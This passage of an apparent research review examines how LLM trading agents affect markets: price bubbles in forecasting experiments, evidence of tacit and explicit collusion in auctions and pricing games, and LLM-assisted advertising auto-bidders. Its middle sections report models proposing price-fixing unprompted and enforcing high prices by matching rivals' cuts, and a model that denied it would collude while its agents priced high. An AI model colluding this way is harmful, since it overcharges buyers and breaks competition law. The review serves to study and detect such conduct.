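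Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o typically kept the price within 1 of the fundamental value. The price was off by about 5 with GPT-3.5, and the average price in 19 human markets was off by about 21. When six models traded together, with four copies of each, prices stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the third. These models are now old. A steady price also did not require much trading, because the exchange reported the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask if no orders matched.

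*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also found that prices followed an asset's fundamental value more closely as LLM traders replaced traders who placed random orders. The effect was larger for models whose orders responded more strongly to mispricing. However, random traders do not adapt to anyone, so they are an easy baseline to improve on.

The results are much less reassuring when a price depends directly on what traders expect. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, asked six agents to forecast next period's price, and a formula turned the forecasts into the current price:

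price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

If every agent forecasts the fundamental value of 60, the price is 60. If every agent forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared optimistic forecast nearly comes true. The agents earned money for accurate forecasts and did not place bids, so the experiment tests their expectations more than their trading. A bubble was defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

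In markets with six copies of one model, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 and GPT-5 Mini stayed very close to it. Four of the 15 models formed a bubble every time, and a fifth did so in 40% of runs. Human groups had formed bubbles in five of six markets. The definition of a bubble is lenient, since GPT-4o Mini never formed one but kept the price 26% too high on average. Reasoning did not always make markets calmer, as Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only with reasoning turned on.

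Some of the stable behaviour may also come from memory. When Saxena and colleagues showed the models the instructions, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini identified the human experiment that this one copied. Gemini sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its prompt. None of the models could give the height of the human bubbles.

A model that was stable when trading with its own copies did not necessarily stabilise a market that included other models. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, but about half of the mixed runs produced a bubble. Some of these bubbles began after a long calm period.

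A trader who insists on the fundamental value can earn nothing if the others forecast much higher prices. If five agents forecast 500 and the sixth forecasts the fundamental value of 60, the price is about 409. An agent earns nothing in a period if its forecast is off by more than 7, so the sixth has to start following the others. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both did this when Saxena and colleagues put each in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B.

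| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwen agents | Periods from start of bubble to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | not given | not given | 6.6 |

Gemini soon began to predict the other agents' forecasts and base its own on those predictions. It earned more than they did, but bubbles rose and burst faster than in an all-Qwen market. GPT-5 Mini shifted its forecasts more gradually from the fundamental value to the trend, which slowed the bubbles but left it earning less than its rivals. An owner choosing between these two models by profit would have picked Gemini, which made the market less stable.

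## Whether high prices mean collusion

Some of the price bubbles in the forecasting experiments grew because agents followed each other's forecasts, which is not collusion. Researchers often use the term when bids or prices settle at levels that benefit one side of the market, and they have reported collusion among LLM bidders and sellers in several experiments. They apply it to quite different behavior, from written agreements to fix prices to two agents that both happen to bid low.

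### One reminder in the prompt

The most direct evidence from an auction is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. In March 2024 they put two GPT-4 bidders into the first-price auction that Banchio and Skrzypacz had used for Q-learners. Both bidders had the same known value, and each run lasted 300 rounds. After every round, each bidder learned whether it had won and the lowest bid that would have won. Its prompt also contained records of up to 100 past rounds and the plans and insights it had written for itself.

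Two versions of the prompt told the bidder to maximise long-run profit and explore many strategies. One added that lower bids lead to lower payments, and so to higher profits when the bidder wins. The other added that higher bids make winning more likely. Both statements are true, and neither mentions how to treat the rival.

| Reminder in the prompt | Average profit per bidder, as a share of the item's value | Share of value left for the seller |
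|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments | 0.115 | 77% |
| Higher bids win more often | 0.006 | 99% |

The last column shows the seller's share, which is whatever the two bidders don't keep. In the one-shot equilibrium, the seller would get everything. The Q-learners left the seller only 24%, but bid competitively once they could see the lowest winning bid. The GPT-4 bidders had that information from the start, and with the first reminder they still kept almost a quarter of the value.

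Twelve runs per wording with a model from 2023 is a small sample, though the gap is large. The bigger problem is that we can't tell from the bids why they stayed low. Each bidder may have feared that a higher bid would start a bidding war, or it may have taken the reminder as advice to bid low, whatever its rival did. Both explanations fit the broad definition of algorithmic collusion used by Fish and colleagues, which covers any outcome that is better for the agents than competition and that nobody designed them to produce.

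The researchers looked for the cause in a separate pricing game, where two sellers with a cost of $1 set prices repeatedly. The competitive price is $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both sellers would charge $1.92. GPT-4 sellers charged more than the competitive price, and in February 2026 GPT-5.2 sellers averaged $1.79. To test whether concerns about a price war affected prices, the researchers reset finished GPT-4 runs to an early round and replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding one. Prices rose by about 4 cents, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. A seller's price also tended to follow its rival's previous price, which the researchers read as a sign of reward and punishment.

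### When sellers can talk to each other

Those agents could communicate only through their bids and prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave sellers a message channel. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100, and five sellers valued it at $80. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The main comparison used GPT-4.1 for the agents, with ten sessions per condition. The last column below gives a rough count of trades, calculated as the sellers' profit divided by their average margin.

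| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages, with a warning about monitoring | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, warning and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. But they seem to have sold far less, and their total profit was no higher. The ranges of uncertainty for both price and profit overlap, so it is unclear how talking affected what buyers paid. Its effect on what sellers tried to do is clearer. When a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's reasoning without the messages and scored it for coordination from 1 to 4, the scores were significantly higher for sellers who could talk.

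Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90 as higher than competition would produce. But with five buyers and five sellers, supply equals demand at every price from $80 to $100, just as it did between the two tariffs in the energy market, and $90 is only the price that splits the gains equally. Besides creating urgency, the CEO's message warned sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if their margins were poor. A seller who then held out for $96 was following instructions, whether or not the other sellers cooperated.

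*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on an online forum, reports much more blatant behaviour. Three LLM buyers and three LLM sellers traded in auctions for eight rounds. They could send each other private messages, but the prompt didn't suggest how to use them. Sellers proposed minimum prices, took turns winning and urged each other to keep prices up. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, "We must stay firm and not undercut."

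OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and gave each game an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. o3 was also one of the models playing, and 51% of its own games scored that high. The scores measure suspicious conduct, not how far prices rose above a benchmark, and some of the conduct that scored highly was closer to competition. In a game where sellers could not message each other, DeepSeek R1 arranged with a buyer to trade at 32 and wrote that they should undercut the others. o3 gave that game a 10. Private deals like this may well break an exchange's rules, but a seller who undercuts its rivals is not helping to keep prices up.

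The quoted messages between sellers are still strong evidence that models will propose price-fixing unprompted. Such a proposal is an attempt at an explicit agreement, which is what competition law targets. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so evidence of it has to come from how the agents behave.

### What holds a cartel together

Suppose an item is worth $1 to both GPT-4 bidders and each bids 77 cents. Each wins half the time and earns 11.5 cents per round on average, which matches the profit in the experiment. If one bids 78 cents instead, it wins for certain and earns 22 cents.

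Whether that extra cent is worth bidding depends on how the rival responds. If the rival punishes it by bidding 99 cents in the next round, almost no profit is left for anyone, and the deviator loses about 11.5 cents, more than the 10.5 it gained. Both bidders then have a good reason to stay at 77. But if the rival would keep bidding 77, a bidder could earn 22 cents every round by bidding 78, and it stays at 77 only because it has never tried anything better. The record of bids is identical in the two cases. Economists use the term collusion only for the case with punishment, because there the low bids survive even when bidders understand their options.

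Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, express the condition as a minimum level of patience. Let C be each agent's profit per round while both cooperate, D the profit in a round of cheating, and N the competitive profit. If the rival punishes cheating by competing forever afterwards, cooperation lasts only if each agent values next round's profit at no less than

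(D − C)/(D − N)

of this round's. For the two bidders, this is (22 − 11.5)/22, or 48%. If the rival notices cheating only with probability ρ, the minimum becomes

(D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

It rises to 65% if the rival notices half the time and to 82% if it notices one time in five. Hiding the bids should therefore make tacit collusion harder, if the threat of punishment keeps the bids low.

### Copying a market to see what a rival would do

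Punishment is hard to observe because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, get around this with an audit that forces an agent to cheat in a copy of its market. Their main tests use the same pricing game as Fish and colleagues. They also study a trading market, but no sealed-bid auctions. The test has four steps:

1. Two agents play until the market reaches the state of interest, and the software saves it, including both agents' histories and notes.
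2. The software copies the market and, in the copy, forces one agent to cut its price for a single period. One version of the test uses a cut of 10%, and another uses the cut that would earn the most in that period.
3. The original and the copy both continue with the same random seeds, so any systematic difference between them comes from the cut.
4. The researchers compare the rival's next prices in the two markets and calculate whether the cut raised the deviator's profit over the following periods.

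If both firms charge $1.81 and the deviator cuts to $1.63, the rival's response is 1 if it also moves to $1.63 and 0 if it stays at $1.81. Even without a cartel, a firm that cares only about this period's profit would typically have a response of 0.29 to 0.44, because its best price falls when its rival gets cheaper. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it is larger than that and the cut does not pay.

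They also checked that the test can detect an agent known to punish. Qwen3-8B sellers instructed to hold the monopoly price and respond to price cuts had a response of 1.72, and the price cut lost money. In another check, they multiplied costs and prices by ten, which is like switching to a smaller currency unit and should make no difference to a firm that reasons about its market. If a price that looked collusive moves towards the competitive level after this change, the agent was probably following a rule of thumb about numbers.

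| Agents in the pricing game | Outcome | Rival's response | Did the most profitable one-period cut pay in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 86% of the way to monopoly profit | 1.30 | No |
| Small LLM trained against copies of itself | Near-competitive prices | 0.00 | No clear effect |
| Small LLM trained against a rival that copied its last price | Twice cost | 0.00 | Yes |
| Small LLM trained against a rival that undercut it | Twice cost | 1.00 | No, in 7 of 9 training runs |
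| Qwen3-8B, prompted | Above the monopoly price | 0.09 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | Near-competitive prices | 0.23 | No clear effect |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | Cartel-like prices in 2 of 8 sessions | 1.01 | No clear effect |

The responses for Q-learners and Qwen3-8B are to the most profitable cut, and the others are to a 10% cut.

### Equal profits, different strategies

The small LLM in the table is Qwen3-0.6B, trained with a form of reinforcement learning that makes the more profitable of several sampled answers more likely. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high, because the rival would match any cut. When two agents trained this way faced each other, both charged about $2, twice their cost. Neither would have responded to a price cut as the training rival did, so either could have earned more by undercutting the other.

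The version trained against a cheater learned to match its rival's price. Two copies of it also charged about $2, and they earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, compared with 1.50 for the other pair. But this pair did match a 10% price cut in full. Outcome measures did not distinguish the two pairs because both charged the same price in nearly every period.

Even the matching pair enforced its high prices only weakly. Its $2 price was already above the monopoly price, so a cut of up to 5% was profitable even when the rival matched it, while a cut of 20% lost money. A 10% cut lost money in only four of the nine training runs. None of the LLMs learned to start the price war that would have deterred the cheater, even though it would have been profitable. They almost never tried one, so training had no success to reinforce. Q-learners try every price, and 49 of 50 learned to start a price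 war, though they needed 30 times as much experience.

Among prompted models, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. Most of the others priced high or low for reasons unrelated to their rival. Microsoft's Phi-4, for instance, set its price 85% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When all amounts were multiplied by ten, a change that would not affect a real cartel, it charged slightly less than the competitive price.

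GPT-5.2 provides the best evidence that an LLM can enforce high prices without training or instructions to do so. It matched a 10% price cut almost exactly, whereas a version told to care only about the current period responded by 0.45 and soon returned to its old price. Its written plans also contained explicit rules for matching a rival's cuts. But its average profit over the eight sessions was 1.14 times the competitive level, with an uncertainty range of 0.87 to 1.41. Fish and colleagues' 21 runs of the same model imply a ratio of about 1.22, so the studies agree fairly well. Their runs lasted 300 periods, compared with 100 for Tran and Yu's sessions, two of which ended with prices still falling.

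### Words and correlations as evidence

The audit also tests the two kinds of evidence that earlier studies relied on. One is the tendency of a seller's price to follow its rival's previous price. Fish and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.10 for this tendency under the prompt that produced the highest prices. Tran and Yu found a coefficient of 0.21 with gpt-oss-20b sellers that were told to ignore future profits and therefore had no reason to punish anyone. Prices can also move together because both firms respond to the same market.

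The other kind is what agents write. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Open-weight models (those anyone can download) mentioned them in up to 16% of responses and did not retaliate. In the trading market, Qwen3-8B agents with a message channel mostly proposed acting together, but none threatened to punish defectors or responded when an agent deviated. An LLM judge that reads only the messages would probably conclude that these agents were conspiring. The coordination scores in the two auction studies are therefore weaker evidence about prices, although proposing to fix prices may itself be a legal problem.

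In that trading market, a few agents know what an asset is worth and can raise their joint profit by all trading less. Q-learners moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading, but when one was forced to deviate, its rivals didn't react. Q-learners that considered only current-period profit traded even less. Random price movements had made some large orders look unprofitable, so the algorithm had stopped trying them. Prompted LLMs barely adjusted their orders to the volume of other trading. The same pair of Qwen3-8B traders looked highly competitive in a quiet market and more restrained than a cartel in a busy one.

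The audit forces a deviation for only one period, so it would miss agents that punish only repeated cheating. It also requires a market that researchers can copy. The study trained only tiny models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model it tested in the pricing game.

A first-price auction would need a different baseline. When a rival bids 78 cents for an item worth $1, a bidder maximizing only its current-round profit should bid 79. That is a large response to a one-cent deviation, but it isn't punishment. A stronger sign of enforcement would be a bid well above the amount needed to win, followed by a return to 77. Nobody has yet reported this test for the GPT-4 bidders, so their low bids remain compatible with both explanations.

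### Electricity generators with market power

Reinforcement learners in a simulated electricity market are a useful comparison because the market's structure alone can raise prices there. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained four generators, none of them language models, to bid to supply a small grid. When power lines are full, distant generators can't deliver, and a local one can charge more without anyone's cooperation. The study compared 18 versions of the market. Prices were modestly above the competitive level when lines had ample capacity and much higher when lines limited delivery.

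The researchers then chose three suspicious cases with limited lines and applied three criteria for tacit collusion:

- **Punishment.** After one generator starts to maximise its immediate profit, the others should lower their bids for a while, hurt the deviator and then return to their old bids.
- **Dependence on memory and patience.** Generators retrained with almost no memory and little concern for future profit should find it harder to coordinate.
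- **Temptation.** A generator should be able to gain at first by deviating, but end up with less once everyone else has adapted.

Two low-demand cases met the criteria for punishment and temptation. In one of them, only two of the three rivals reduced their bids much, but that was enough to hurt the deviator. A third, medium-demand case also had prices above the competitive level but met none of the criteria. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute its prices to market power.

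The retraining results are harder to interpret. The researchers had expected short-sighted generators to bid more competitively, but bids did not fall consistently. The punishment did disappear in the two low-demand cases. The researchers count this as support for collusion, which is reasonable as evidence that the punishment depended on memory and patience. But much of the price increase remained after the punishment disappeared, which implies that it had another cause. If a regulator ended the collusion in those markets, prices might change little until someone built another power line.

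The forced deviation here lasted several rounds, unlike Tran and Yu's one-period cut, so it could detect agents that respond only to persistent cheating. But the three cases were picked because they looked suspicious, so they can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be among learning generators.

### Differences that bring prices down

If punishment holds prices up, they should fall when one agent is impatient or can't see what its rival charged. Keppo and colleagues tested this in the same pricing game, with sellers based on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. They told patient sellers to value next period's profit at 95% of this period's, and told myopic sellers to ignore the future. A run ended when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

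| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| Both myopic | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Both patient, one without its rival's price history | 7% |
| Both patient, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Patient LLM and a Q-learner that had stopped learning | 2% |
| Patient LLM and a Q-learner that was still learning | 8% |

Each figure comes from ten runs. The effects of patience and data match the theory's predictions, but the study didn't force any deviations, and some results have simpler explanations. In the run described in detail, the seller without its rival's price history chose $1.60 early and stayed there. Its better-informed rival tried a higher price, got no response and settled at $1.55. A seller that kept its price fixed would have produced the same prices, whether or not either seller's strategy involved punishment.

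A difference in model size barely affected the final price, but it more than doubled the time the sellers took to settle on it. The larger model set a fairly steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually learned to stay close to it. Firms that buy different versions of a model therefore can't assume the difference will keep their prices competitive.

The number of sellers also mattered, but less than the study suggests. The study compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The same demand formula gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five.

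| Patient sellers | Price | Reported increase | Increase over the competitive price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Prices fell when a fourth and a fifth seller joined, but even the lowest of the five sellers' final prices, $1.51, was well above the competitive level. Three sellers arrived at $2, exactly the price a monopolist would choose for three products. That looks like perfect coordination, but $2 is also a round number and twice the cost, where Tran and Yu's trained models also ended up.

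### Language models against Q-learners

The mixed markets most closely resemble markets where firms buy their software from different suppliers. Keppo and colleagues first trained pairs of Q-learners against each other until their strategies stopped changing or they reached a billion rounds. They then matched one Q-learner from each pair against an LLM. The LLM often tried to hold its price steady and wrote that this would encourage cooperation. But the Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and the LLM eventually cut its own price to keep its customers.

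Keppo and colleagues conclude that the algorithms could not interpret each other's signals. Tran and Yu's results suggest a more specific reason. Their Q-learners cut prices after any departure from the pattern they had learned, even when a rival raised its price. An LLM that raised its price to invite cooperation might therefore have triggered a price war. The two studies trained their Q-learners separately, so this is only a plausible account.

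The low prices in these markets are also somewhat uncertain. None of the mixed pairs met the study's standard for a stable price, which is hard to meet when a seller keeps jumping between prices. For such runs the study reports the lower of the two prices in the last period, so the average customer may have paid more than the table shows. The 8% increase with a Q-learner that was still learning is slightly larger than the 7% increase with unequal data, which the study classifies as moderate collusion.

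### Harm without a cartel, and what to do about it

There is a good case for judging markets by their prices alone. Overpaying harms buyers just as much when the sellers' software was following a habit rather than colluding. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators can't verify how human executives reach their decisions either, and that prices are the only practical evidence when a model's inner workings are opaque. Asking the model doesn't help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, the answer was no, even though GPT-4 sellers in their experiments charged high prices.

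Keppo and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini shows that high prices can seriously harm buyers even without a successful cartel. Two patient sellers charged an average of $2.31, which was 57% above the competitive price and well above the $1.92 that would have earned them the most. According to the demand formula, buyers would purchase about 60% less than under competition, while the sellers would earn only about 7% more.

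The same model also made large mistakes by pricing too low. When told to avoid collusion, two patient sellers charged $1.04, barely above cost. In this market, no price below $1.25 maximises a seller's immediate profit, whatever its rival charges. The instruction protected buyers at the sellers' expense, so a firm that noticed would soon remove it.

Investigating the cause of high prices is useful because it determines how long they will last and what would lower them. In Tran and Yu's market, where sellers expected punishment for price cuts but never punished each other, a firm that cut its price by 10% gained 39% of a period's competitive profit over the following periods. An ordinary competitor would discover this sooner or later, and the high price would collapse. Where rivals match every cut, a competitor that cuts its price may lose money and give up. In that case, a regulator can weaken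 the punishment by restricting access to rivals' prices, or make coordination harder by encouraging new sellers and different algorithms.

None of those measures would lower a price that is high because power lines are full, and restricting information can make matters worse when bidders are mistaken rather than colluding. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners needed to see the lowest winning bid to learn what they had missed. But bidders that punish each other can use the same information to find out who cheated. An auctioneer with two low bidders would therefore need to know whether they are mistaken or colluding before deciding whether to publish the bids.

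## Combining a language model with a numerical bidder

In the experiments so far, language models mostly chose their own bids, at most a few thousand times per run. An advertiser's software may enter hundreds of thousands of auctions a day, each lasting a fraction of a second, all on a single budget. The advertising systems of 2026 therefore use the language model for a smaller part of the task and calculate the bids with a numerical program.

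### One multiplier for a whole day of auctions

Advertisers bid separately for each showing of an ad, called an impression. Most of them want conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups. Let vᵢ be the predicted chance that impression i leads to a conversion and cᵢ its price, and let xᵢ be 1 if the advertiser wins the impression and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget B and a limit C on the average cost per conversion, the auto-bidding problem is to maximise

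Σ xᵢvᵢ

while keeping

Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ B and Σ xᵢcᵢ / Σ xᵢvᵢ ≤ C.

*LBM* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that the best bid is a weighted sum of the impression's value and its contribution to each limit. With only these two limits, the sum reduces to λvᵢ, so the advertiser only has to choose the multiplier λ.

Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $600 and a limit of $8 per conversion. During the day, second-price auctions offer four kinds of impressions, 1,000 of each.

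| Kind of impression | Chance of a conversion | Price | Cost per conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $0.10 | $5 |
| B | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| C | 1% | $0.10 | $10 |
| D | 4% | $0.60 | $15 |

A bid of λvᵢ wins whenever the cost per conversion is below λ. Raising the multiplier λ therefore adds impressions in order of increasing cost per conversion.

| Multiplier | Impressions won | Conversions | Spending | Average cost per conversion |
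|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | A | 20 | $100 | $5.00 |
| $9 | A, B | 70 | $500 | $7.14 |
| $12 | A, B, C | 80 | $600 | $7.50 |
| $16 | A, B, C, D | 120 | $1,200 | $10.00 |

The best multiplier is $12. It can exceed the $8 limit because the limit applies to the average, and the cheap conversions from A offset the expensive ones from C. With a multiplier of $16, the budget would run out halfway through the day, after 60 conversions at $10 each.

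The right multiplier depends on the whole day's prices, which nobody knows in the morning, and it changes when rivals change their bids. If every price rose by half, the advertiser would need a multiplier above $12 to win B, but A and B together would then cost $10.71 per conversion, which is over the limit. The advertiser would have to accept fewer conversions. Auto-bidding software usually adjusts the multiplier at intervals, typically every 30 minutes according to Li and colleagues, which reduces a day of auctions to 48 decisions.

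### Learning from logs

Most recent systems learn these adjustments from logs of past auctions, because every trial in a live market costs money. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *HOBA*, warn that a program exploring in a live market can exhaust a budget within minutes.

Offline reinforcement learning (RL) uses the logs to estimate the long-run value of each adjustment in each situation. The main difficulty is estimating the value of adjustments that the logs don't contain. If past software only used multipliers from $8 to $12, the estimate for $30 is a guess, and a program that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick guesses that are too optimistic. An offline learner can't discover the mistake by trying the adjustment, as a live learner soon would. The standard methods address this in different ways: conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimates for unfamiliar adjustments, batch-constrained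 Q-learning (BCQ) considers only adjustments close to logged ones, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns without evaluating unlogged ones.

Generative sequence models treat bidding as a prediction task. The best known, the Decision Transformer, processes a logged day as a series of steps, each recording the conversions still to come that day, the current situation and the adjustment that followed. The model learns to predict the adjustment from the rest. In use, the operator enters a high target for the remaining conversions, and the model produces the kind of adjustment that preceded such results in the logs. Li and colleagues point out that a bad adjustment can also precede a good result if later adjustments made up for it, so the model may learn to repeat mistakes.

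### Why the language model doesn't place each bid

Wu and colleagues' advertising platform allows 100 milliseconds for each bid. Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter language model took 2.5 seconds to answer on a powerful graphics processor, and a 32-billion-parameter model took 8.9 seconds. Even without a time limit, one copy of the smaller model would need about two weeks to answer 500,000 bid requests one at a time, but it could make 48 half-hourly decisions in two minutes.

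Li and colleagues also tested whether a language model could make those 48 decisions alone. They gave Qwen2.5-3B (3 billion parameters) the campaign's history as text and asked it to reason and name an adjustment. It spent only 74% of the budget and got 289 conversions, while a Decision Transformer got 364. Its cost per conversion was 12% below the limit, so it could have bid more.

The comparison looks different on the usual score, which penalises a campaign for exceeding its limit:

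score = conversions × (limit/actual cost per conversion)², with no bonus for costs below the limit.

The prompted model scored 286, below the Decision Transformer's 329. It scored slightly above IQL (281) and far above CQL (171) because both RL methods won more conversions but paid too much for them. When conversions were rare, the prompted model scored 23.4 and IQL scored 30.0. Li and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is inadequate, but their result is weak evidence about the models that bid in the earlier experiments, which were much larger.

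### Four ways to divide the work

The four designs below all use *AuctionNet* (2024), a benchmark from the Chinese retail company Alibaba. It combines a simulated advertising market with a dataset generated from that market. The dataset covers 10 million impressions, 48 competing bidding agents and more than 500 million auction records.

LBM and HOBA come from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. In LBM, a language model guides a smaller model, and in HOBA it sets limits for other programs. *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding* (Zhu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SemBid, which uses a language model only to turn sentences into numbers. *Strategy-Aware Parameter-Efficient Adaptation for LLM-based Auto-Bidding* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, which adds a small number of parameters to a language model and trains them so that the model can choose the multiplier.

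| Design | What the language model contributes | What it cannot change | Score | Best offline RL method | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBM | Advice to raise or lower the multiplier | The exact adjustment | 348 | 281 | 334 |
| HOBA | Hourly bid limits and spending targets | Individual bids, or the fixed range for each setting | 338 | 306 | 323 |
| SemBid | A numerical encoding of short sentences | The multiplier | 412 | 378 | 392 |
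| SAGE | The multiplier for each interval | The budget and the cost limit | 349 | 321 | 334 |

These scores are for a normal budget on the version of the benchmark with many conversions. Each design beat the baselines in its own study, but scores can't be compared between rows because the test set-ups differ. CQL, for example, scored 171 in Li and colleagues' tests and 296 in Wu and colleagues'. Such differences are much larger than any design's lead over its best competitor.

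### Advice every half hour

LBM's larger model, LBM-Think, reads a summary of the last four intervals, compares the cost per conversion with the limit, and recommends raising or lowering the multiplier. LBM-Act, a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters, reads this recommendation and detailed numbers from the last ten intervals, then produces the adjustment. LBM-Think writes its recommendation before the next interval begins, so the only delay is the 63 milliseconds LBM-Act takes to run.

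Li and colleagues first trained the smaller model, LBM-Act, to reproduce logged adjustments. They discarded any advice that contradicted the direction of the logged adjustment, so that LBM-Act would learn to follow the advice it received. Then they trained the adviser, LBM-Think. For each situation, LBM-Think wrote three pieces of advice, LBM-Act turned each into an adjustment, and a separate program estimated the adjustments' long-run value. LBM-Think learned from the best piece of advice if its estimated value was higher than the logged adjustment's. This training put no real money at risk, but it depended entirely on estimates from old data.

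Training the adviser in this second stage raised LBM's score from 320 to 348, compared with 329 for the Decision Transformer. With an untrained adviser, LBM obtained 376 conversions but went 2% over the cost limit on average. Increasing the untrained adviser's size from 3 billion parameters to 7 or 32 billion made almost no difference.

The advice influences the multiplier but does not fully determine it. When Li and colleagues replaced the adviser with a constant instruction to increase bids, LBM-Act spent 96.9% of the budget and its score fell to 315. With a constant instruction to decrease bids, it spent 89.4% and its score fell to 325. Advice that responds to the situation therefore improves the score.

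However, a much simpler change than adding a second model to reason about the score achieved most of LBM's gain. The ordinary Decision Transformer had been trained only to maximise conversions, although the score also penalises high costs. When Li and colleagues included the cost penalty in its training target, its score rose from 329 to 343, leaving LBM only 5 points ahead.

### Limits every hour

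HOBA divides the work among three layers. Once an hour, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a description of the campaign and three similar cases from its records. It diagnoses any problem and chooses settings for the next hour, including the minimum and maximum bids, the spending rate and how much to explore. After that hour, it compares the results with its forecast and records a lesson. Every two minutes, a program that learns by SARSA, a method similar to Q-learning, chooses which of several trained bidders to use. The chosen bidder then calculates the individual bids.

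Ordinary code keeps each of GPT-4o's settings within a fixed range, so the highest permitted bid cannot exceed three times the target cost per conversion. If the model's answer is invalid, the code queries it again up to three times, then keeps the previous settings. Another rule typically limits the change between consecutive bids to 20%.

Wu and colleagues write that these restrictions guarantee that every bid stays within the budget and cost limits. But the restrictions can't guarantee that a campaign's average cost stays within its limit, because many permitted bids can still add up to an expensive day. In the live test described below, 6.8% of HOBA's spending went to campaigns that missed their cost target.

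To respond to changes in the market, HOBA also tests whether recent rewards come from a different distribution than earlier ones and, if they do, temporarily doubles its exploration. This mechanism needs no language model and is a more careful version of the change detection that could have helped the simple bandits.

To find out how much GPT-4o contributed, Wu and colleagues replaced parts of the system and ran the benchmark again.

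| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full HOBA | 338 |
| A small neural network chooses the hourly settings | 322 |
| Fixed rules choose the hourly settings | 315 |
| No learned choice between bidders | 302 |
| Random choice between bidders | 280 |

Using GPT-4o instead of a small trained network improved performance by about 5%, and the SARSA layer contributed more than that. All the benchmark figures are somewhat inflated because the study ran each configuration 30 times and averaged only the best five results. If results are normally distributed, that average is about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, which favours methods with more variable results.

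The live evidence is more valuable. From December 8 to 14, 2025, Wu and colleagues ran HOBA on 20% of a large platform's ads and compared it with the existing system, a Decision Transformer with rule-based settings.

| Measure | Existing system | HOBA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending in campaigns that met their cost target | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Share of budget spent | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| Value of conversions | $18.5 million | $20.0 million |
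| Value per dollar spent | 2.15 | 2.22 |

The value of conversions rose by 8.1%, but roughly half of that came from spending more of the advertisers' money. The return on each dollar was 3.3% higher than under the previous system, which engineers had refined for more than three years. Because HOBA replaced that whole system, the live test doesn't show how much of the gain came from GPT-4o and how much from the SARSA layer or the wider choice of bidders.

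GPT-4o cost about 8 cents per campaign per day, only about 0.03% of the test campaigns' average daily budget of about $250. In Bazaar, where the models gave an answer for every auction, fees could take a large share of the profit.

### Text as an extra input

SemBid uses a language model only to encode text. A program fills in templates to produce three short texts describing the campaign's task, its recent history and a strategy, such as "Budget is sufficient; bid aggressively". The language model, whose weights stay fixed, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A Decision Transformer takes the embeddings along with the usual data and outputs the multiplier.

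Before building the system, Zhu, Luan and colleagues tested how well different inputs predicted logged bidding actions. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the actions that a prediction explains.

| Input | R² |
|---|---|
| Text matched to the wrong situations | about 0 |
| Text embeddings alone | 0.121 |
| Numerical features alone | 0.880 |
| Both, simply joined together | 0.850 |
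| Both, with a network that learns when to use the text | 0.886 |

The embeddings contain relevant information, since shuffling them removed their predictive power. But they can't replace the numbers, because a phrase like "Budget: 80%" loses the detail that separates a good multiplier from a slightly worse one. Four of the five methods of adding text gave worse predictions than the numbers alone. The paper describes the benefit of combining the two as significant, though an increase from 0.880 to 0.886 is very small.

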